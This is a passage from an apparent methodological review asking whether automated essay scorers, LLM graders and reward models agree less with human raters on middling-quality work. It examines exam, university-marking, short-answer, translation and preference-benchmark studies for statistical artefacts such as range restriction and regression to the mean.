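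This is the best support in these records for the view that middling work is harder to score, but it's weaker than it looks. An essay gets a total of 0 or 6 only if both readers, or an expert, gave it the lowest or highest rating. Essays on which the two readers were one point apart always get totals from 1 to 5, so the scoring rule puts these disagreements in the middle of the scale. Clipping also makes errors rarer at the ends of the scale.

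The engine also seems to have had trouble with the weakest low-confidence essays. Humans gave 17% of the low-confidence essays a 0 for ideas, while the engine gave a 0 to only 6%, so it matched at most about a third of the human zeros. Its exact agreement across all ideas scores in this sample was 38%, so it did worse on the weakest essays than on average. The appendices don't show how individual human and engine scores pair up, so they don't allow a similar calculation for most other scores.

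### Marks pulled towards the middle

General language models also avoid extreme marks when grading university work. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They tried 27 versions of the marking instructions on 153 assignments, chose the most accurate version for each model, and tested it on the other 608. British universities mark out of 100, and 70 or more earns a First, the highest class of degree.

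The three models' marks all clustered around 61. The table shows how far the machine marks were above or below the human ones.

| Human mark | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

So the models were far too lenient on weak work and far too harsh on strong work. Their average error was smallest, at 3.8 points, on assignments that humans marked from 60 to 64, but a small error in the middle can simply mean that a model gives nearly everything a middling mark. A program that gave every assignment a 61 without reading it would never be more than three points out in that range.

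When human marks differed by ten points, the machine marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. Regression to the mean accounts for part of this. The correlation between human and machine marks was roughly 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the model and university. At a correlation of 0.5, a ten-point difference in human marks would correspond to an average difference of five points in machine marks, even if both sets of marks were equally spread out.

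The rest comes from the machines' narrower spread of marks, which was 46% to 83% of the human spread. Some narrowing reduces squared error, which is lowest when this fraction equals the machine's correlation with the human marks.

By that standard, Gemini's marks at Cambridge were too close together, with 46% of the human spread and a correlation of about 0.58 with the human marks. Claude's marks at Nottingham were too spread out for their accuracy, with 83% of the human spread and a correlation of only about 0.46. Yet sorting the assignments by human mark makes both models look lenient on weak work and harsh on strong work.

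Corsi and colleagues told the models to avoid bunching their marks in the middle, but this made none of them more accurate and made Claude slightly worse. They also averaged the three models' marks, but the problem remained because the models tended to make the same mistakes. All three were wrong in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

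Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points and raised its kappa from 0.39 to 0.46. Stretching the marks to match the spread of the human marks raised kappa further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6, because stretching enlarged Claude's mistakes along with the real differences between assignments.

Corsi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wetzler and colleagues, who found the same leniency and harshness in machine marks for undergraduate psychology essays. Models trained on human exam scores show both tendencies more mildly. Gayed's model put 60% of the TOEFL essays in the medium band, compared with 54% for human raters.

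Squeezed scores matter less for a reward model than for an exam, because a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Ranking assignments in the wrong order is more serious, and the modest correlations at the three universities show that the models often did this also. Corsi and colleagues don't report whether the models misordered middling assignments more often than weak or strong ones.

### Why exam records leave the causes open

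A model's accuracy at a given score level may depend as much on the quality of the human scores as on the model itself. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) trained eight kinds of model on 27,683 essays from the TCF, a French language exam with six levels from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). Two raters had scored each essay, and a third had also scored some of them. Nearly all the models were most accurate at A1 and A2, and accuracy generally fell from B1 upwards. The best model scored essays too high at levels up to B2 and too low at C1 and C2. It placed only about 40% of the C2 essays at C2 and about 56% at C1.

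The researchers first suspected that the writing features they measured, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, don't distinguish advanced writers well. They then tested the same model on 961 essays that had each been scored by 9 to 55 raters. Its accuracy dropped at A1 and A2 but rose sharply at every other level, including C2. This made them suspect that the problem was the original human scores, because the exam's official description of C2 is vague and pairs of raters may apply it inconsistently.

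But the 961 essays also had a different mix of levels. The researchers chose them to resemble a normal exam sitting, while the larger collection was roughly balanced across levels. As with the TOEFL bands, changing how common each level is can change the accuracy at each level, so better human scores may not be the only reason for the shift.

The human baseline changed too. In the larger collection, individual raters matched the official level 75% of the time and the best model 60%, but those raters' scores had helped set the official level. Each rater had much less influence on the official level of the 961 essays. There, two randomly chosen raters matched it 59% and 65% of the time, and the best model 67%.

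The best model matched the official level less often when the human raters disagreed. In the larger collection, it matched on 66% of essays when the two raters had agreed, 52% when they were one level apart and 35% when they were two levels apart. Some essays may be hard for everyone to judge, or the official level may be wrong more often when raters disagree. Both probably contribute, but scores from only two raters aren't enough to separate the two effects.

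Models misgrade some mid-level essays for reasons that have little to do with their level. One TCF candidate typed "è" in place of nearly every "e", perhaps because of a keyboard problem. Human readers could easily follow the text and put it at B1 or B2, but the model put it at A1. Wilkens and colleagues found that their best model relied heavily on spelling and vocabulary errors to recognise the lowest levels. A table of results by level would count this essay as a mid-scale error, even though its unusual spelling was the cause.

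Accuracy within a single band can also vary between universities. Among assignments that humans had marked in the 60s, the average of the three language models' marks was off by 5.4 points at Manchester Metropolitan University and 2.4 points at Cambridge. The two universities had different assignments, students and markers, and each assignment had only one final human mark, so researchers can't tell whether the Manchester work was harder for the models to judge or its human marks were less consistent. To find out, they would need several people to mark the same assignments independently.

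## Controlled comparisons of human and machine graders on the same answers

In the most direct test of whether machines do worse on middling work, two human experts and several machines marked the same answers to two biology questions. For *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) collected 304 answers in Hebrew from 152 high-school students. One question asked how carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke makes exercise harder, and the other asked why a shortage of red blood cells (anaemia) has the same effect.

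Answers to every question were graded on the same ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer's score was the number of criteria it met. The expert who had developed the questions and criteria marked every answer. The researchers treated these marks as correct and compared them with marks from a second expert in biology education, a fine-tuned model and three general language models.

The fine-tuned model was a set of classifiers, one for each criterion on each question, built on a Hebrew version of the small language model BERT. The researchers trained them on answers to the same questions from 669 earlier students. The general models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They graded one criterion at a time, using a prompt with instructions and ten marked examples, five that met the criterion and five that did not. The researchers took the majority of each model's three verdicts on each criterion.

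### Counting wrong criteria

The study measures disagreement with the Manhattan distance, which here is the number of criteria on which a rater differs from the reference expert:

distance = |h₁ − m₁| + |h₂ − m₂| + … + |h₁₀ − m₁₀|

Here h₁ is 1 if the reference expert credits the first criterion and 0 if not, and m₁ is the other rater's verdict on that criterion.

Suppose a student writes that carbon monoxide takes oxygen's place in the blood, so smokers "have less energy" to run. One of the real criteria is whether the answer mentions a change in the rate or amount of energy production. The reference expert might find "have less energy" too vague to count, but credit five other criteria. If a machine credits the energy criterion and misses one of those five, it is wrong on two criteria, so the distance is 2. Both totals are 5, so comparing totals would show perfect agreement.

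The table gives average distances on the smoking question at five of the eleven score levels.

| Reference score | Second expert | Fine-tuned model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o, 10 examples | GPT-4o, 2 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 2.45 | 2.09 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 2.70 | 2.40 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 1.44 | 1.22 | 2.44 | 2.33 | 2.61 |
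| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.2 almost always agreed with the expert on perfect answers, but it misjudged more than a quarter of the criteria on answers that scored 5. Clipping at the ends of the scale cannot cause this pattern, because a rater can get anywhere from zero to ten criteria wrong whatever the answer's score.

A fixed error rate for each criterion can't explain the larger distance at middle levels either. On answers that meet no criteria, a machine can err only by giving false credit, and on perfect answers it can err only by missing credit. On any other answer, it can make only one of these errors on each criterion, depending on whether the answer meets that criterion. If the chance of each error didn't depend on the rest of the answer, the average distance at any level would therefore be at most the sum of the distances at 0 and 10. For GPT-5.2 on the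 smoking question, that sum is 1.19, less than half the actual distance at level 5. The model evidently graded the same criteria less accurately when the answer was partly correct.

If middling answers were hard for any grader to mark, the second expert should also have struggled with them. The next table averages the results separately for the two lowest and two highest levels (0, 1, 9 and 10) and for the four middle levels (4 to 7).

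| | Smoking: ends | Smoking: middle | Anaemia: ends | Anaemia: middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o, 10 examples | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o, 2 examples | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

The second expert did slightly worse in the middle of the quality range, by 0.1 or 0.2 criteria, while GPT-5.2 did worse by about 1.9.

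But the second expert was unusually well prepared. The two experts had marked some of the earlier students' answers together, then marked 130 independently, with kappas from 0.89 to 0.98 across the criteria. They also reviewed the criteria again before the second expert marked the test answers. The nearly flat human line shows that people can mark partly correct answers consistently once they have agreed what counts. Nobody tested a biology teacher with only the written instructions and ten examples, who might have done much worse.

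### The effect of more marked examples

The need to agree on what counts probably also explains why the fine-tuned model did better on answers of middling quality. Whether "have less energy" refers to energy production is partly a matter of convention. A full explanation meets the criterion under any sensible convention and a blank answer fails it, so a model can mark either with little information about how the expert marks. Hundreds of marked answers show where that expert draws the line on vague phrases, but ten are hardly enough.

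GPT-4o's results fit this account only loosely. On the smoking question, its average distance at the middle levels fell from 3.1 with two examples to 2.4 with four, but was 2.5 with six, 2.8 with eight and 2.3 with ten. Most of the benefit came from the first few examples. On anaemia, the distance fell more steadily but by less, from 3.1 with two examples to 2.5 with ten.

Besides having more data, the fine-tuned model was a different kind of model, with a separate classifier for each criterion, and the expert whose marks set the standard in the test had also marked its training answers. On the smoking question, Claude came close to it on mid-range answers with only ten examples, so a large set of marked answers isn't the only way to reduce these errors. More data also brought no advantage on the best answers. On perfect anaemia answers, the fine-tuned model got 1.18 criteria wrong on average,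 while GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o got none wrong. It was nearly as inaccurate on those answers as on mid-range ones, so its anaemia results are weak evidence that accuracy drops in the middle of the range.

Studies of essays provide similar evidence, though only for overall agreement. Corsi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yancey and colleagues of short essays by second-language writers, in which GPT-4 came close to human agreement only when its prompt included scored examples. Even then, it did worse than a conventional model trained for the task.

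### How secure the biology result is

The two questions concern the same process and share the same criteria, so the second is a weak check on whether the result extends to other subjects. The samples are also small. With 152 answers spread over 11 score levels, each level has about 14 on average, and the study doesn't report the number at each level or any significance tests. At level 9 on the smoking question, the averages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that only about six students got that score.

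Individual cells in the first table are therefore unreliable, but the general pattern is more reliable. The researchers tested six combinations of GPT model and number of examples at the four middle levels of both questions, and the average distance exceeded 2 in 47 of the 48 results. These results aren't independent, because the models are related and marked the same answers, but a few odd answers at one level could not account for all of them.

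The reference expert's marks also determined each answer's level, though ideally someone else would have set the levels. But the two experts disagreed on so few criteria that errors in the levels are unlikely to explain a gap of two criteria.

Claude's results are harder to explain. It was the best of the general models on the smoking question and by far the worst on anaemia. It credited an average of 5.57 criteria to anaemia answers that met none, which is worse than tossing a coin for each criterion. Its errors then fell fairly steadily as answers improved, to about two on the best ones. This looks more like a general tendency to award credit than a particular difficulty with middling answers. The researchers took their prompts from earlier work with GPT-4o and did not adapt them for the other models. An unsuitable prompt may have caused the problem, and may also help explain why GPT-5.2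 did no better than the older GPT-4o.

### A strict judge of web research

An LLM judge can also disagree with people in the middle of the quality range because it is consistently stricter. *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark from the VeriGUI Team, gives AI agents research tasks that require collecting many facts from the web. An LLM judge compares each agent's answer with a correct one and scores it from 0 to 10. To check the judge, the team had people rescore 50 answers from one agent, ten from each of five bands of the judge's scores.

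The table shows how often the two scores fell in the same band. The middle column sorts the answers by the judge's score, as the team did, and the last column sorts the same answers by the human score.

| Score band | Judge's band: humans agreed | Human band: judge agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to under 2 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 8 |
| 2 to under 4 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 4 |
| 4 to under 6 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 6 to under 8 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
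| 8 to 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 19 |

When the answers are sorted by the judge's scores, agreement drops sharply in the middle and is perfect at the top. When they are sorted by the human scores, agreement at the top is only about half, because people gave 8 or more to nine answers that the judge had scored from 6 to just under 8. The last column can't give general rates, since the team chose the answers by the judge's score, but it shows how much the apparent pattern depends on whose scores are used for sorting.

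People never put an answer in a lower band than the judge did, and they usually put middling answers exactly one band higher. They could not go higher on answers the judge had put in the top band. Regression to the mean may explain the higher human scores in the lower bands, but not in the 6-to-8 band, where it would pull human scores down.

The judge was probably stricter partly because its prompt described it as a strict evaluator and included an instruction to deduct points for partly correct answers. If the human scorers were more generous with partial credit, they and the judge would disagree most on those answers, even if both saw the same mistakes. The team collected only one set of human scores, so it couldn't measure how much people would have disagreed with each other.

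Despite the low agreement on bands, the judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.92, and 92% of the judge's scores were within two points of the human score. A consistent shift of this kind would do little harm in a reward model.

Two LLM judges can also disagree about answers that mix correct and irrelevant information. The VeriGUI Team had OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 each score the answers of four research agents eight times. For three of the agents, the judges' average scores were within about 1.3 percentage points of each other. For the fourth, which ran on o4-mini, o3's average score was 26% and GPT-5's was 21%. The team read the answers and found that GPT-5 often rejected those that combined the correct information with irrelevant material.

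### Earlier studies of partly correct answers

Several earlier studies report that machines are most reliable at the extremes of answer quality, but their measures often make this result more likely. In *Can an AI-tool grade assignments in an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) had GPT-4 grade 25 solutions that language models had written to a problem about an electrical circuit. GPT-4 graded each solution about 15 times, giving scores from 0 to 4 for qualities such as the argument and the numerical result. Kortemeyer, the only human grader, found that GPT-4 reliably recognised clearly correct and clearly incorrect solutions but varied more on those that deserved partial credit.

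GPT-4's scores for the numerical result of a solution with a single algebraic slip averaged 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.6, so it often scored the same result differently. Every score for the best solution was a 4. But 4 is the top of the scale, so scores that average 4 must all be identical, whereas scores that average near 2 can vary widely.

Kortemeyer also grouped the solutions into low, medium and high clusters, once by the human scores and once by GPT-4's. GPT-4's clusters matched the human ones for all three low solutions, eight of the ten medium ones and ten of the twelve high ones. These counts show no sign that GPT-4 had particular trouble with medium solutions.

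A much larger study has a similar problem with a different measure. *LLM-based automatic short answer grading in undergraduate medical education* (Grévisse, 2024) compared GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro with teachers on 2,288 answers from 12 courses, each marked by one person. After converting all grades to a scale from 0 to 1, Grévisse plotted the difference between the human and machine grades against their average, and saw closer agreement on completely wrong and completely correct answers. Such a plot always narrows at the ends, because two grades that average 0.05 can't differ by more than 0.1, while two that average 0.5 can differ by as much as 1.

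The models in the study agreed with teachers on some extreme answers but not others. When GPT-4 gave full marks, the teacher had done the same 91% of the time, compared with 72% for Gemini. But both models gave a median grade of 0.33 to answers that teachers had marked as completely wrong. Teachers could perhaps trust GPT-4's full marks and check its other grades themselves.

*Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts* (Hassanein, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) reports results by quality band for 2,358 dental exam answers. Three human experts scored every answer out of 12 for clarity, accuracy, completeness and language. ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek-3 scored the same answers without seeing any examples.

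| | Incorrect (0–5) | Borderline (6–9) | Ideal (10–12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4: correct band | 63% | 49% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-3: correct band | 81% | 69% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-4: average error in points | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-3: average error in points | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Both models put borderline answers in the wrong band most often, but their scores were furthest from the human ones on incorrect answers, which they tended to overrate. The first result is partly due to how the bands are arranged, since only the borderline band has a neighbour on each side and its answers can be misplaced in either direction. Some of the counts behind the band percentages don't add up, and the study doesn't report human agreement for each band. Still, the larger scoring errors on incorrect answers are evidence against a general rule that machines are worst at grading answers of middling quality.

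### From checklists to overall preferences

The biology experts had a list of ten criteria. People who compare a chatbot's responses usually have to decide what matters as well as whether each response achieves it, so they may disagree about middling responses much more than the experts did.

In a small physics study, *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), four instructors and GPT-4o marked 20 handwritten exam answers. For the first ten, they gave each of six skills a single score based on the whole answer. For the other ten, they used a checklist that awarded points for specific steps. GPT-4o agreed less with the instructors on mid-level answers than on strong or weak ones, but under the first method the instructors also agreed poorly with each other on those answers. The checklist made scoring more consistent overall.

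That comparison is weak evidence at best, because the two methods were applied to different answers and each set of ten had only a few at each level. A checklist doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024), two people marked physics explanations with yes-or-no criteria, and on one of the three questions they agreed so little that the researchers brought in a third person.

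Larger studies also find that machines agree with people less when the grading standard is loosely defined. *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (Jade and Yartsev, 2025) compared ChatGPT with human graders on 557 medical answers. Agreement was poor overall, worst on criteria that called for evaluation or analysis, and better on checklist criteria. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports strong agreement on fairly well-defined tasks, such as rating how similar two sentences are, but only moderate agreement on moral choices.

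Some of this disagreement reflects disagreement among the human graders themselves. Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, had three doctors and six language models mark 902 answers to 12 medical questions. Four of the five questions on which the doctors agreed least were also among the hardest for the two best models to mark. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) finds the same connection in essays. On one measure, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores was 0.79 where the human raters had fully agreed and 0.56 where they had partly disagreed.

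So on open-ended preferences, human agreement may well drop for answers of middling quality, along with the machine's, and the gap between them could be smaller than in the biology study. A reward model learns from many thousands of human choices, which makes it less like the language model given ten examples and more like the fine-tuned model, whose agreement dropped less. But the fine-tuned model learned the conventions of one careful expert, whereas a reward model usually learns from many people, who may each use different standards.

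The biology study also doesn't show whether the machines would have ranked the answers wrongly. If a model wrongly credits three criteria on every middling answer, the order of those answers doesn't change. But if the errors go in both directions, a worse answer may gain a point while a better one loses three, which can reverse their order. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues counted the misjudged criteria but didn't report how many were wrongly credited, so pairwise accuracy can't be calculated from their results.

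## Tests of reward models on human preferences

Most tests of reward models on human preferences sort pairs by the difference in quality between the two responses, not by how good the responses are, so they can't show whether a reward model is weak in the middle of the quality range. The few tests that do vary how good the responses are mostly cover the top of the range.

### Clear and marginal preferences

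In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues describe two reward models that Meta trained for its chatbot, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose the better of two responses, each from a different version of the chatbot. They also said whether the chosen response was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, with "unsure" counted in the last category. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches and held back 1,000 from each batch for testing.

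| Test pairs | Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |

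Pairwise accuracy falls steadily as the gap in quality between two responses narrows, and on near-ties it is only a few points better than chance. Each gap category may mix good, middling and bad responses, so these figures support only the conclusion that reward models are weak at telling apart responses of similar quality.

People also find close pairs hard to judge. Touvron and colleagues note that annotators agreed with each other more often when the responses were clearly different. In a separate evaluation of finished chatbots, three people rated each pair on a seven-point scale. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, a measure that corrects for chance. It was lower when the two chatbots were about equally good, as with the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, than when one was clearly better.

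A rough calculation suggests how much of the reward model's error was avoidable. If the helpfulness model always picked the response that most people prefer, and the majority was the same size on every pair in a category, its 54.7% accuracy on near-ties would mean that a second annotator agreed with the first about 50% of the time. That is believable when the first annotator was unsure. Its 80.7% accuracy on the clearest pairs would mean only 69% agreement, which seems low for pairs on which one person saw a large difference. The model therefore probably made some avoidable errors on the clearest pairs, but may have been close to the best possible accuracy on near-ties.

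The categories have a flaw because the same annotator supplied both the preference and its strength. An annotator who misreads a response may strongly prefer the worse one, and the test then counts the reward model's correct choice as an error on a clear pair. If other people had rated the gap in quality, accuracy on the clearest pairs might well have been higher.

Near-ties also do little to show which reward model is better. On helpfulness pairs, the model trained for helpfulness beat the one trained for safety by 16 points in the top category, 10 in the next, 7 in the third and 2.5 on near-ties. A test made up mostly of near-ties would make a suitable reward model and an unsuitable one look almost the same.

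Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on the mix of gaps in a test. Meta's helpfulness model was right on 63% of Meta's own helpfulness pairs but on 72% of Anthropic's. Anthropic had discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences, which probably accounts for some of the difference. But the two sets also contain responses from different chatbots, and Meta trained the model on public preference data as well as its own, so the mix of gaps is probably not the whole explanation.

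Meta also tried to teach its helpfulness model about the size of the gap. The researchers subtracted a margin, m, from the chosen response's lead before calculating the loss:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m))))

In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for near-ties. When the preferred response scores one point higher, a margin of 3 raises the loss from 0.31 to 2.13, so the model learns to score clearly different responses further apart. This raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but accuracy on near-ties was 54.3% with the margin and 54.5% without it. The margin also moved more of the scores into two groups near the extremes.

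As the chatbot improved, annotators increasingly had to choose between two good responses, so the share of near-ties rose sharply from batch to batch. Because the responses in a pair became closer in quality as overall quality rose, a reward model tested on each batch in turn could appear to be getting worse at judging good responses when only the comparisons had become harder.

### "Similar" responses from Chatbot Arena

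Accuracy drops very little on similar responses in another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduce in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. It includes 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The answers come from 20 leading models of the time. The accuracy figures exclude pairs that users called a tie.

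| Scorer | All pairs | Similar responses |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (best reward model) | 66.6% | 65.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B (largest rise among reward models) | 62.9% | 64.1% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward (largest fall among reward models) | 61.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o as an LLM judge | 67.7% | 67.2% |
| Always prefer the longer response | 59.8% | 61.3% |

Across the 13 trained reward models, accuracy was on average about half a percentage point lower on similar responses, and four of the models did slightly better on them. The apparent conflict with Meta's results probably comes from a different meaning of "similar", which Frick and colleagues don't define. If it meant nearly equal in quality, users' votes would be close to random and accuracy should have dropped towards Meta's 55%.

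The responses may instead be similar in wording or content even though users clearly prefer one. They evidently differ in length, since always choosing the longer response matched users' votes slightly more often on these pairs than on the full set. The comparison suggests that superficial similarity doesn't make a pair hard to judge, but it doesn't test the effect of quality gap or quality level. Each pair has only one user's vote, so there is no human baseline for estimating how far above 67% a reward model could score.

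### Pairs at the top of the range

Bai and colleagues varied quality level more directly. They shifted each reward model's scores so that all the models had the same average on a held-out set, then measured accuracy on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold. Accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Reward models may be weak at the top of the range, perhaps because the training data held too few very good responses, but raising the threshold also narrows the gap between the two responses' scores, which could also explain the fall.

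The narrower gap alone could produce a large drop. Suppose a reward model is perfectly calibrated at every quality level, and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If the two scores in a pair are independent, the Bradley-Terry formula gives these accuracies:

| Pairs included | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 72% |
| Both scores above average | 65% |
| Both at least one standard deviation above average | 61% |
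| Both in the top third | 63% |
| Both in the middle third | 57% |
| Both in the bottom third | 63% |

This model has no particular weakness at the top, but it appears to get worse as the threshold rises. It would also appear weakest in the middle third, where scores are closest together. The actual threshold was based on the reward model's own score, and the helpfulness models were well calibrated, so accuracy was almost bound to fall as the threshold rose.

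A well-calibrated reward model could still be less accurate on high-quality responses, so only human ratings of both the responses' quality and the gap between them could separate the two explanations. Bai and colleagues compared human judges with each other on a mixture of about 320 test pairs, but not on high-scoring pairs separately. Across the mixture, the largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

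The shortage of very good responses in the training data is easier to fix. Anthropic's researchers retrained the chatbot and the reward model roughly once a week for about five weeks, using new comparisons of the latest chatbots' responses. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and many more high-scoring responses to the data. It's a sensible remedy, although the evidence that the new responses were better came from the reward models' scores.

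Researchers can also vary the quality of the responses a reward model judges by using questions with checkable answers, which removes human disagreement. For a second part of their benchmark, Frick and colleagues had four language models answer questions in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions, with each model answering each question 32 times. A program marked every answer right or wrong. The researchers mostly kept questions that the model had answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time.

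They then measured how well each reward model separated correct answers from incorrect ones, using the area under the ROC curve. This is roughly the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over the 13 reward models, the area was 0.62 for answers by Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, 0.58 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini was the strongest of the four, so this is some evidence that reward models have more trouble judging answers from stronger models. But the researchers removed questions that a model got right nearly every time. A strong model loses most of its easy questions this way, so the ones left for GPT-4o-mini were probably harder. Claude 3 Haiku is a weaker model, but its answers were almost as difficult to judge, which also suggests that the answering model's ability isn't the only cause.

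The best evidence of weakness on high-quality responses comes from machine translation. Human experts marked translations by deducting one point for a minor error and five for a major one, and Agrawal and colleagues counted a translation as high quality if it lost fewer than five points. The table shows how closely several automatic metrics matched the experts' marks when they compared different translations of the same text.

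| Metric | All translations | High-quality translations | Share of correlation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.41 | 0.18 | 44% |
| CometKiwi-XL (larger) | 0.43 | 0.22 | 52% |
| CometKiwi-XXL (largest) | 0.46 | 0.33 | 72% |
| COMET | 0.46 | 0.20 | 44% |
| MetricX-23 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 67% |
| GEMBA-MQM (prompts GPT-4) | 0.46 | 0.37 | 80% |

Range restriction alone can't explain why COMET lost more than half of its correlation while GEMBA-MQM lost only a fifth, since the two started with equal correlations. Among the three versions of CometKiwi, the larger models kept more of their correlation. That fits the idea that telling good responses apart takes a more capable model, and it means some metrics really are weaker at judging the best responses.

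Even GEMBA-MQM made systematic mistakes there. It often found no errors in GPT-4's translations where human experts had found some, so it may favour the output of the model it runs on. These tests don't separate out mid-quality output, so they don't show whether agreement with humans is weaker there.

### Ordinary and disputed responses

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the middle of the range. The researchers sampled 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as writing a story or a slogan. Twenty-five people independently rated the quality of each of the 750 responses from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models, four LLM judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score for a response was the probability it assigned to that response.

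To find responses of similar quality, they removed outliers at both ends of the range. They kept responses whose ratings lay between

Q1 − k × IQR and Q3 + k × IQR

Here Q1 and Q3 are the ratings a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list, and IQR is the difference between them. The filter removes more responses when k is smaller, and the researchers tried values from 0.5 to 3. They found that correlations with the human ratings dropped significantly for all three kinds of scorer.

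The filter keeps the middle of the range, and restricting the range would lower the correlations even if reward models agreed with humans equally well at every level of quality. The lower correlations therefore don't by themselves show that agreement is weaker in the middle. If human ratings follow a bell curve, this restriction has the following effect on a correlation of 0.50.

| k | Responses removed | Correlation after filtering |
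|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 4% | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.49 |

The correlation could therefore fall from 0.50 to 0.37 under the strictest filter without any loss of skill in the reward model. If the real ratings have a long tail of very bad responses, removing that tail would lower the correlation further.

Random error in the human ratings adds to the problem, even with 25 raters. If their ratings of a response have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average rating has a standard error of 0.24. If the true quality of the remaining responses has a standard deviation of only 0.3, even scores that matched true quality exactly would have a correlation of just 0.78 with the average ratings.

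Reward models are at a further disadvantage if the correlations combine responses to all 50 prompts, because their scores aren't comparable across prompts. Filtering out the best and worst responses reduces the real differences in quality but not the meaningless differences in scores between prompts.

Jiang and colleagues also tested pairs, which avoids that disadvantage because both responses answer the same request. For each of the 50 requests, 25 people compared ten pairs of responses. The researchers then kept only the 60% to 95% of pairs that people most often considered similar in quality. On these pairs, differences in model scores matched differences in human scores less well than on the full set. Like Meta's near-ties, this tests small gaps, and it supports only the conclusion that the models are weak at telling near-equal responses apart. Range restriction also contributes to the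 drop, because the filter removes the pairs with the largest differences.

The study also found that models match human ratings less well when people disagree. The researchers measured disagreement about each response by the entropy of its 25 ratings, which is 0 when everyone gives the same rating and highest when each of the five ratings is equally common. When they looked only at the 2% to 16% of responses with the most disagreement, they again found substantially lower correlations with human ratings.

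As with the Texas essays, responses that raters disagree about tend to average near the middle of the scale. A response whose ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5 averages 3. Sorting these responses by average rating might therefore show weak agreement between reward models and humans in the middle, even if the cause was disagreement among the raters.

The smallest groups of disputed responses also have only 15 responses each (2 per cent of 750), so an observed correlation of 0 has a margin of error of about ±0.5. Even the largest group has only 120, which reduces the margin to about ±0.18.

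A reward model that reflected divided opinion would give two responses nearly equal scores whenever people were evenly split between them. Jiang and colleagues argue that current reward models instead give different scores to responses that people like equally, which would lead training to favour one of them for no good reason.

Their correlations don't establish this. A reward model that gave all the disputed responses nearly the same score, in random order, would also have a low correlation with human ratings, but it would do much less harm in training. Researchers could test this more directly with the 25 preferences for each pair, by checking whether the difference in reward is close to zero where people split 13 to 12 and large where 24 of the 25 agreed.

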